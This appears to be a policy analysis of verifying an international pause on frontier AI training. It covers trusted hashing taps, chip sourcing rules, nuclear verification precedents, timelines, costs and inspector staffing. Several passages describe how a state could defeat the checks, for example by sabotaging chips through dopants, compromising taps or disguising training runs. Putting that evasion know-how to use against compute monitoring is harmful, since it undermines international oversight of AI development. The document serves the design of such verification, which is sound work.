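
*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes the next stages. In autumn 2012, the team measured real plutonium at Dounreay, Scotland, to test whether the ratio of two isotopes exceeded an agreed threshold. It then improved the analysis and tested it on standard samples in 2014. The team also wrote one version of the software in a high-level language and another in assembly code to learn which would be easier to authenticate.

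After eight years, the device was still a research tool, and the two governments warned that operational use would be challenging. They were also allies with a strong interest in the project's success. The United States and China would start with less trust, although a government that needed equipment quickly could spend far more than this small project did.

In a 2010 exercise, the British hosts withheld the building plans for security reasons and would not discuss how the weapon containers were made. The Norwegian inspectors therefore could not judge whether their seals or radiation detector would work, or whether the host could fake a measurement. A verifier would face the same problem if it had to order taps without cable plans and rack drawings. Høibråten adds that some seals did not suit the surfaces and vehicles in the earlier exercise, and that inspectors relied on seals only for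 short periods.

### Princeton's 1970s processor

Princeton researchers tried to make the electronics simple enough to inspect. Their first device, which *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes as a low-cost platform for prototypes, used a commercial board called Red Pitaya. But the board's processor and circuit layout are proprietary, so outsiders cannot fully check them.

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) replaced the board with an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, a 1970s design, has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, mapped its whole circuit and built working copies from individual transistors.

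Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust a 1970s chip such as the 6502. It has so little computing power that a hidden program would have almost no room to run. It is also implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device that nobody had yet designed. The second reason applies only to old stock, because a factory making 6502s today could alter them.

The device works in five steps:

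1. A detector turns each gamma ray into an electrical pulse, whose height depends on the ray's energy.
2. A custom card converts the height into one of 256 values.
3. The computer counts 262,144 pulses, which takes two to three minutes at a typical rate.
4. It merges the counts into 12 broad energy bands.
5. It compares them with a record from a trusted reference warhead, using χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² ÷ Tᵢ, where Mᵢ is the measured count in band i and Tᵢ is the reference count.

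The object passes if χ² is below an agreed limit. In tests with ordinary radioactive sources, the prototype detected subtle differences between signatures. Its add-on cards still contain newer parts, including a power module and a converter chip, which inspectors would also have to examine. Kütt and Glaser conclude that no earlier information barrier was accepted by both sides in almost thirty years, and their own device is a demonstration rather than a finished product.

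A chip like this is far too slow for a network tap. The Apple IIe can read at most about 20,000 bytes a second, while a 10-gigabit link carries 1.25 billion bytes a second, more than 60,000 times as much. The chip might suit slower tasks, such as reading a power meter or comparing short verdicts from three recomputation clusters.

### What a trusted national supply costs

The US military has long worried about altered chips, even in equipment that no rival will inspect. Under the Trusted Foundry programme, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency signed a ten-year agreement with IBM in 2004, reportedly worth about $600 million. GlobalFoundries took over IBM's chip factories in 2015. In September 2023, it announced a new ten-year defence contract with a spending ceiling of $3.1 billion.

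That ceiling averages $310 million a year. At an assumed $5,000 a wafer, the 6,800 wafers of FPGAs in the earlier example of 10 million accelerators would cost $34 million. The contract covers many kinds of chips, so its value reflects more than the price of security. The comparison still suggests that a verifier would pay mainly for access to a secure factory, with vetted staff and controlled handling, and that buying fewer devices would reduce the cost only a little.

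The programme also shows that such a supply can be fragile. The department depended heavily on IBM for advanced trusted chips, and IBM then decided to leave the business. A factory that the Pentagon trusts also wouldn't meet Beijing's needs, so a pause would need at least two secure supplies.

Under Cankaya's strict standard, a party should distrust any information-processing chip that it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. The Xilinx FPGA in Cankaya's cost estimate might not meet this standard, because Xilinx has relied on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. An American verifier that applied the rule literally would have to choose a domestically made FPGA, which might be older or slower.

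### Four sourcing rules

In **joint manufacture**, both sides design the device together and watch its production. This needs the fewest units, because one device can serve both parties. The earlier example site with 100,000 accelerators would need 3,130 devices, one for each tap point, and their parts would cost about $18 million. But both governments would have to approve every design change, and their staff would have to guard the production line. Preparation would probably take years, judging by the UK–Norway project, and the device would still contain a chip that one side could suspect.

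**Random selection** lets the inspector take some finished devices apart. MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides develop the device jointly and that the host then certify several identical copies. The inspector chooses one copy for use and takes at least one other home for any test it likes. The remaining copies go into storage under both sides' seals. This assures the host that it has certified the copy in use, and the inspector that the host could not predict the choice.

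Large orders make this method cheaper per device. To have a 95% chance of finding an alteration that affects 1% of a batch of 9,400, inspectors would have to destroy about 290 devices, or 3%, with parts worth $1.7 million. With merged links and only 1,170 devices, they would still have to destroy about 260, or 22%. For a fleet order of 940,000, destroying about 300 would be enough in principle to find an alteration affecting 1% of the order. But a prover might alter only 94 devices, all at one site, and inspectors would then need to destroy nearly 30,000, with parts worth about $170 million.

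Laboratory time could be a tighter limit than the supply of parts. If a laboratory needed a week to compare each chip with its design, 290 chips would take it more than five years. MacArthur and colleagues also warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, partly because both sides must guard the devices between selection and use.

**Separate suppliers** avoid the need for a device that both sides trust. Each party supplies its own device, and the system accepts a result only when the outputs agree. Warhead measurement offers a modest precedent. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) reports that Russian weapons scientists evaluated a trusted processor developed by Sandia, then began developing their own. A later American proposal, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, similarly divides the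 supply of a single device.

With three suppliers, the example site needs 9,400 devices and $55 million of parts, three times the figures for joint manufacture. It also needs three development programmes, three stocks of spares and a procedure for disagreements. Cankaya lists as an unsolved problem how a device could securely raise an alarm when its output conflicts with that of rival devices. The advantages are that the three teams can work in parallel and none has to open its factory to a foreign government.

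Simple optical parts are the easiest for both sides to inspect. A splitter copies light, and an isolator lets light pass in only one direction. Cankaya would strengthen a one-way link by using a sender without a receiver and a receiver without a laser, so the equipment at the far end has nothing to reply with. Splitters on the link would let the prover watch for any light travelling backwards. These parts use existing production lines and usually cost far less than an FPGA, but they can only copy and direct data, so other equipment has to calculate the hashes.

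| Sourcing rule | Effect on volume at the example site | Effect on cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint manufacture | 3,130 devices | $18 million in parts, plus joint design and supervision | Slow agreement on a shared chip |
| Random selection | About 290 more in a batch of 9,400 | $1.7 million in parts, plus laboratory work | Some alterations may survive inspection |
| Separate suppliers | 9,400 devices | $55 million in parts, plus three development programmes | Disputes when outputs differ |
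| Simple optical parts | Additional splitters and one-way links | Small for each part | Cannot process data |

The best combination for an urgent retrofit is probably separate suppliers for the chips and simple optics for the connections between them, with random inspection of both. This is close to Cankaya's plan. Tripling the number of devices is expensive, but a government in a hurry can find the money more easily than it can wait eight years for joint development.

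### The dispute over a shared chip

Cankaya wants researchers to give much lower priority to developing general-purpose processors or AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. One reason is that researchers have shown how a factory could sabotage a chip by changing its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. The sabotage adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. Selecting chips at random for inspection is therefore less useful, because the inspection might not detect the sabotage.

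Even if both sides trust a chip, a flaw in a tap's transceiver could corrupt the data before the chip receives them. Cankaya argues that securing a transceiver's signal processor takes years and costly infrastructure, even for one country's own use. Experience from nuclear arms control also suggests that such equipment is hard to secure, and Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

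Cross-checking makes cheating harder. The prover would have to compromise the verifier's device, and possibly a third party's, and make them all produce plausible false hashes. It would also have to succeed every time, because one visible failure could expose the violation.

Other researchers are more open to shared equipment. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that a few years of intense work could make rules for data-centre computation verifiable at scale. One of their schemes combines narrow-purpose devices in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified. This would concentrate the most difficult inspection in one building. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", but they list it among the projects that must start early.

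Open designs make a shared chip more plausible, because either side can examine the full circuit for itself. Ansari reports that the designers of FlexHEG, the proposed monitoring system for accelerators, recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for its guarantee processor. Both are open designs for small security circuits that check a computer's software at startup. Google has backed both, and AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia also helped develop Caliptra.

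A public design does not solve the dopant problem, but it lets each country build the same circuit in its own factory and compare the outputs, which may be its greater value. But a mistake in the design would affect every copy. For hashing, the parties could instead publish a precise specification and let each supplier design its own circuit. The hashes would still have to match exactly, but a design error would be less likely to defeat all the devices at once.

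### China's objections to Nvidia's chips

China has shown how it may react to monitoring from an American supplier. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or remote kill switches.

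The regulator published no technical evidence, and China also had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards domestic chips. But its suspicion of American equipment had some basis. In August 2025, news outlets reported that American officials had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The reported trackers were hidden in the shipments, not built into Nvidia's chips, but a Chinese inspector would still have good reason to take apart any monitoring device from the United States.

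The dispute was about functions that one country might impose on another without its consent. It is a reason against relying on Nvidia's firmware or location software to verify a pause, however quickly Nvidia could supply them. China might still accept a device with an agreed purpose, a published design and a Chinese counterpart beside it.

### More assurance can expose more secrets

Even a device that works as agreed can reveal too much. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each additional assurance of compliance may expose valuable information, while protecting that information leaves more doubt. It cites the negotiations of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty that followed did not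 ban underground tests.

The same article predicts that AI will make the conflict worse. A series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing base is, and better analysis might later extract more from the stored reports. The article's proposed remedy is "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. The article treats whether this could work against a hostile state as conjecture.

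Cankaya's taps partly provide this remedy, because the prover sees every hash that the verifier receives. But if each hash covered a fixed number of packets, the verifier could still tell how busy a pod was from the number of hashes per hour. The prover could hide this pattern with filler traffic, although this would require more storage and give the verifier more data to check.

A pause may ease the conflict, since verification would mainly need to establish whether training has stopped. The example in War on the Rocks is harder because large training runs continue and each side must declare them. A pause that allows only inference would leave fewer new research secrets to protect, although customers' data and existing models would remain sensitive.

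### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The greatest difference is the number of devices. The next table compares the IAEA's equipment with the earlier estimates for 10 million accelerators.

| Equipment | IAEA | Pause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 1,563 | 156,000 | 100 |
| Seals | 24,800 | 630,000 | 25 |
| Measuring systems or hashing devices | 1,097 | 940,000, or 117,000 with merged links | About 860, or 107 |

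The IAEA made 27,900 seal checks in 2021, about 100 for each of its 275 core inspectors. At that rate, checking 630,000 seals once a year would take about 6,200 inspectors, and checking them monthly would take about 75,000. A specialised team could work faster, since IAEA inspectors have many other duties, but a pause would still need either seals that transmit their own status or far fewer seals, perhaps on rooms instead of racks.

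The devices would also work under different conditions. A warhead detector runs for minutes or hours, and its designers can require that it store no secret data when switched off. A tap has to run for years while confidential data pass through it. But a tap is easier to test. MacArthur and colleagues note that an inspector can hardly bring kilograms of plutonium to check a warhead detector, whereas either side can send a tap a known file and see whether the hash is right. Such tests would catch ordinary faults but not hidden functions.

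Reciprocity is also weaker in compute monitoring than in arms control. MacArthur and colleagues expect a host to behave well partly because it will soon be the inspector in the other country. But the United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, so American companies would host most of the monitored hardware. They would have more secrets at risk from a faulty design, and Chinese inspectors would have far more equipment to authenticate than American inspectors would.

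## Estimates of the cost, time and bottlenecks of the changeover

Installing the equipment to verify a pause would take far longer than announcing the pause, even with separate suppliers working in parallel. Published estimates range from a few weeks to six years, partly because some begin when a tested device is ready to install and others when engineers start designing it.

### Published deployment times

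The shortest figure, weeks or months, is Cankaya's requirement for deploying retrofit equipment, not a forecast. Any unfinished research, such as making exact reruns work on frontier models, would add to that time.

The informal analysis of inference monitoring that proposed the 95% and 0.01% performance levels considers which measures governments could install securely with around a year's notice. Its author, who spent about a week on the subject, thought that governments could unplug backend cables and limit bandwidth in that time, could probably set up rerunning of outputs and accounting for spare capacity, and might not be able to implement memory wipes.

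Scher and Thiergart give the longest estimates, which cover both design and installation. They assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. A "high" feasibility rating means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the mechanism needs some innovation, which a group of fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year.

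| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time to design and install |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a site | High | Under 2 years |
| Limits on network links between pods | High | 1–2 years |
| Sensors for power use or network traffic | High | 1–3 years |
| Rerunning part of the declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
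| Data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |
| FlexHEG, the monitoring system attached to each accelerator | Medium | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their estimates, which date from November 2024. They put the world's stock of high-performance AI chips in the low millions at the time, and thought that mass-producing sensors for that many chips could take many months or a couple of years. The stock has since grown several times over.

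Baker and colleagues describe what verification would require but do not estimate how many months it would take. They expect whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work to provide some assurance with little preparation. Governments would need to finish the research, manufacture the devices and build trusted clusters to analyse the results before they could use taps and sensors.

These estimates are roughly similar for network limits, at one year and one to two years. They differ more for recomputation, where one estimate is "probably" within a year and another is one to five years.

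The estimates differ most on where recomputation would happen. Scher and Thiergart allow up to six years for a data centre that both sides trust. Cankaya proposes a room with three separate clusters to avoid needing such a data centre, so the "weeks or months" target depends on governments accepting that room. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that it might be faster to have staff live on site with little outside contact and to strictly limit the data that leave the building.

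### From final design to acceptance

Equipment for a pause has to go through final design, security testing, production, installation and acceptance by both sides. The times in the next table are rough planning assumptions for frontend taps covering 10 million accelerators, with three hashing devices at each tap point.

| Step | Assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Final design | Three teams start from existing FPGA taps | 4 months |
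| Security testing | Two rounds of attack and repair, three months each | 6 months |
| Production | Six months to prepare factories, then 100,000 devices a month | 15 months for 940,000 devices, or 7 months for 117,000 with merged links |
| Installation | 200 crews, each fitting 10 tap points a day | 7 months for every link, or 1 month with merged links |
| Acceptance | Ten laboratories each examine one chip a week, for 300 chips in total | 7 months |

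These steps would take 39 months with taps on every link, or 25 months with merged links, if done one after another. Overlapping them would save a lot of time, because factories could prepare during security testing, crews could install devices as they arrived, and laboratories could examine samples from each batch while production continued.

With this overlap, crews would finish tapping every link after about 20 months, and the laboratories would finish about a month later. Production would be the slowest step. With merged links, the crews would finish after about 12 months but the laboratories only after about 18, so acceptance would be the slowest step.

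Acceptance could be faster if each government relied on a device from its own supplier, because neither would have to wait for a laboratory to clear the other side's chips. Merged frontend taps might then be in use after 12 or 13 months, close to the informal estimate of a year. A jointly certified device would take longer, and waiting for redesigned accelerators would take years longer.

Overlapping the steps also risks wasted work. If testers found a serious flaw in month nine, the factories might already have prepared to make the wrong device, and if a laboratory found one in month 15, crews might have to replace equipment at every site. FPGAs reduce this risk because engineers can sometimes correct a flaw by changing the configuration, although both sides would then have to approve the new version.

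The production rate is the weakest assumption. Cankaya lists as an open question how many secure taps factories could make, and how fast. The assumed 100,000 devices a month is about 20 times the rate implied by the earlier estimate of the current market. At 20,000 a month, once the factories were ready, 940,000 devices would take almost four years and 117,000 would take about six months. Merging a pod's links is therefore the most useful way to save time, provided the operator can reroute them without creating an unmonitored path.

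### Installation and downtime

The example of 10 million accelerators has about 312,500 tap points. If a two-person crew fits and tests 10 a day, the work takes 31,250 crew-days, or about 156 working days for 200 crews. At half that rate, the same crews would need well over a year.

Backend taps would take far longer. Cankaya's example pod has 512 ports for links to other pods, which comes to 20 million ports across the fleet. At the same rate, 200 crews would need 10,000 working days, or about 40 years. This estimate is too high, because one housing can hold many splitters and crews could install them at the same time. But even if crews worked ten times faster, the job would take four years, so a verifier would have to tap the most important links first or hire thousands of crews.

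New construction also adds to the work. If computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would double in about seven months, roughly the time the crews need to fit taps to the original fleet. The number of pods would grow more slowly, since newer chips are more powerful, but the crews might still never catch up. The agreement would therefore have to require manufacturers to fit taps before delivering new pods.

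Downtime could cost more than the equipment. If the owner of a $4 billion site writes off the hardware over five years, each idle day costs about $2.2 million and an idle week about $15 million, more than a third of the $40 million that the 1% ceiling allows for equipment.

Lost sales could be much larger. Cankaya estimates that a pod earns about $100,000 a day, assuming it sells 50 billion tokens at $2 per million. If all 391 pods at the site sold that much, the site would lose $39 million a day, or $274 million in a week. Few operators are likely to sell every token they could produce, so this is close to an upper limit.

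Working on one pod at a time would avoid most of the loss. A crew could tap a pod's eight frontend links in less than a day, so even if every pod stopped for a full day, the lost time would equal one idle day for the whole site. That would cost $2.2 million in written-off hardware, or up to $39 million in lost sales. A pod could also keep working if the crew disconnected one link at a time and the other seven carried its traffic. With merged links, the operator would need a spare connection to keep the pod working.

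The start of a pause would be the cheapest time to install equipment. The pause would leave accelerators that had been training models idle until the operator moved inference onto them, so crews could start with those accelerators and the operator would lose few sales.

### Holding a pause together until equipment arrives

For at least a year, governments would need other ways to verify a pause. The simplest is to power down the accelerators and seal them. Scher and Thiergart describe unplugging a whole data centre from its main and backup power supplies, or unplugging only the AI servers while other computers keep running. Inspectors could confirm the shutdown with cameras, power readings or thermal images. If the operator took the accelerators out of their racks and stacked them on a table, inspectors could confirm it at a glance.

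A shutdown gives the strongest assurance and has the highest cost. At $40,000 each, 10 million accelerators cost $400 billion, so leaving them idle would waste about $220 million a day, or $80 billion a year, before counting lost services. Shutting down a whole building would also stop any hospital, bank or government computers inside it. The main weakness is that an operator could break the agreement by cutting the seals and restarting. Inspectors would notice quickly, but other governments would have little time to respond. Storing essential parts elsewhere under seal would slow the restart.

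Inference would still work with the backend links between pods disconnected. Scher and Thiergart base their example on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained across pods of 128 H100s. To combine its weight updates with those of the other pods, each pod would have to send and receive 812 gigabytes about every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A pod that only answers text requests would receive about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

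At one minute per port, 40 workers could unplug the example site's roughly 200,000 backend ports between pods in about ten working days. The remaining connection must also be slow enough to prevent training. Over an ordinary link of 100 megabytes a second, exchanging 812 gigabytes would take over two hours instead of a few seconds, which would make conventional training impractical. Methods that need little communication might still work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such methods could train a model of this size with only 13.1 megabytes a second.

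Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, about a hundredth of that level. Loading the model into a pod at that speed would take around 75 days, so the operator would need a faster connection that opened briefly under supervision, perhaps once every 48 hours. The limit would also block many services that produce images or video, and it would do little against reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference.

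Moving chips to fewer sites would give inspectors fewer buildings to watch. Scher and Thiergart recommend starting the move before any agreement, by offering tax incentives to universities and small companies that place their chips in large data centres. They advise against using military sites, where governments would be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors.

Moving accelerators to another site is most attractive for small clusters. If 5,000 accelerators worth $200 million stood idle for four weeks, the owner would lose about $3 million in depreciation, plus transport costs. That is well below the $12 million cost of a recomputation room at the original site. For large sites, the difficulty is finding enough power at the destination. Shipping also gives a prover a chance to divert chips, and because the move concentrates chips at fewer sites, a government that later seized one would gain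 far more computing power.

Governments could also require all computing power to serve outside customers. AI Futures Project proposes this rule as a stopgap within the United States and expects it to take little time to set up. Companies would keep earning money, but they would have to leave idle any capacity that customers did not want.

The weakness is that outside customers could help train the next model. A developer could have a friendly company generate training data and send it back, or could save its customers' conversations for later use. AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, and that auditors check their internal records. Even then, developers could prepare data for use after the pause and improve the efficiency of existing models. A foreign government would also have to trust the American auditors or send its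 own.

Measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower rewards and interviews, could support any of these options from the start. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which offers informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher estimates that the researchers relevant to frontier AI probably number in the tens of thousands. If each pair of interviewers saw four people a day, 12 pairs could interview about 10,000 researchers in a year. Interviews work only if someone talks or lies badly, so a disciplined government project might still stay secret.

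A workable sequence would begin with a brief shutdown while inspectors counted the accelerators and workers disconnected the backend links. Operators could then restart inference one pod at a time behind slow connections, while auditors watched what the pods served. This would give weaker assurance than a full shutdown but avoid most of its cost. Inspectors could keep accelerators switched off wherever an operator refused access or could not explain its network.

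### Inspectors and engineers

Installation alone would need 200 crews, or 400 workers in total, a small number for the construction industry. Inspectors would be harder to find. If two inspectors watched each crew, the job would take 400 inspectors, more than the IAEA's core group of about 275, and the inspectors would have to understand data-centre networks.

Permanent monitoring would need more people. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five staff, allowing for shifts and leave. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts. Keeping one inspector on duty at each would take about 2,500 staff. Some of those data centres contain little AI hardware, but companies have built many others since.

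The US nuclear industry has a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. According to Scher, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. There are just over 50 of these plants, close to the number of very large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks. Stationing permanent inspectors at the largest AI sites therefore looks manageable, though nuclear plant inspectors work for the operator's own country.

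Scher also proposes full-time auditors inside AI companies and automated review of the companies' code. AI tools could reduce the number of auditors, but someone would have to check that the tools saw all the code and nobody could trick them. During a pause, the auditors would also have to watch small experiments. Scher cites a finding that developers made about half of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, too few to find by searching for hardware.

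The shortage of engineers would begin earlier. Cankaya appeals for people with experience in networking, hardware, security or starting companies. Scher and Thiergart rate recomputation, a trusted data centre and FlexHEG as "medium", meaning that each could take up to 200 experts working for a year. Developing all three at the same time could therefore take up to 600 experts, several times the number who attended the May 2026 workshop.

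AI companies employ many of the people who could fill this gap. A pause would free some of their training and infrastructure staff, who know how clusters behave and how someone might disguise a training run. But a rival government would distrust designs made by these staff, who might return to their employers after the pause. They would be most useful working on their own country's devices and acting as attackers in security tests. China would need its own teams for the same work.

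### Who would pay

If 100 sites like the earlier example held the 10 million accelerators, parts for the full retrofit would cost about $2.8 billion to $4.8 billion with merged links and compact storage. With taps on every link and the upper estimate for storage, the parts would cost $9.6 billion to $11.6 billion. The cheaper version would cost about as much as leaving the fleet idle for two or three weeks.

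Labour would add little to the cost of installation, since 400 installers paid $1,000 a day each would earn $62 million over 156 days. Inspection would be a larger and permanent expense. Employing 2,500 inspectors at $200,000 a year each would cost $500 million annually, and their total pay would equal the cost of the cheaper retrofit after six to ten years.

Research and deployment would probably need different sources of money. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA fund the research. The $84 million a year that IFP wants for CAISI could support prototypes and pilots, but at that rate even the cheapest fleet-wide retrofit would take more than 30 years to fund. Congress would have to provide much more, or operators would have to pay for the retrofit as a condition of running their data centres.

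It makes some sense for operators to pay, because they benefit from restarting their accelerators and a charge of around 1% is small next to the cost of the hardware. But they should not choose the supplier of the verifier's devices, because they would have an incentive to buy cheap equipment that is easy to defeat. They could instead pay into a fund that each government uses to buy its own devices.

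Dividing the cost between countries would be harder. If the United States and China each supplied one of the three devices at every tap point, they would buy equal numbers, although the United States has about seven times as much AI compute. China might consider this unfair. Dividing the cost in proportion to compute would shift most of it to the United States, whose companies would gain most from keeping their data centres open. The agreement would also have to specify who pays for the third device.

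Operators may also demand compensation for downtime. If a pod lost its connection, someone would have to decide whether the verifier's device or the operator's own network had failed. A shared insurance fund would prevent each fault from becoming a dispute between governments, but it would have to exclude operators that refused to keep a spare connection.

### Stockpiling before a pause

Governments could buy equipment in advance so that installation could start as soon as a pause begins. At Cankaya's prices, the parts for each hashing device cost about $5,900, so 117,000 devices for merged links would need about $690 million of parts. Leaving 10 million accelerators idle for three days would cost roughly the same amount.

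A finished stockpile would save about seven months of production time if a tested design existed but the factories had not prepared to make it. Seven months of full shutdown would cost about $47 billion. If interim measures kept nine-tenths of the fleet's value in use, the stockpile would save about $4.7 billion. In that case, it would be worth its cost if the chance of needing it before it became obsolete was above about 15%. This calculation leaves out storage, spare parts and the value of a more reliable pause.

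The case for waiting is that nobody knows what rules the equipment would have to enforce. If an agreement allowed small training runs, a stockpile of frontend taps would provide only part of the equipment needed. Network speeds may also change within a few years, and one government might reject a device that the other designed alone. A warehouse would be a single target for spies, and if they altered the devices or stole some to practise on, having the stockpile could be worse than having none.

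Governments can design and test devices while they wait to buy them. These two steps take ten months in the timeline above, and extra money could not cut a three-month reliability trial to three weeks. Cankaya suggests starting with a small demonstration on inference hardware, using parts already on sale. It would measure real frontend traffic, show how often the taps failed and give governments a more realistic production estimate. Scher and Thiergart add that good verification tools could make an agreement easier to reach, so waiting for its rules before developing the tools might delay the agreement.

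Some parts would be useful under almost any rules. Seals, cameras, splitters and clip-on power sensors are cheap, and inspectors would need them even to verify a shutdown. Blank FPGAs cost more, but governments could buy them before agreeing on the final design.

Factory contracts could cover much of the remaining gap. A government could pay manufacturers to keep a production line ready, store scarce components and give it the right to order 100,000 devices a month. The line would need regular small orders to keep its workers and suppliers in practice, and those devices could go to pilot sites. A stockpile of about 11,700 devices, whose parts would cost $69 million, would cover another million accelerators while production increased. The government could place these orders once independent testers had attacked the design and its makers had fixed the faults found.
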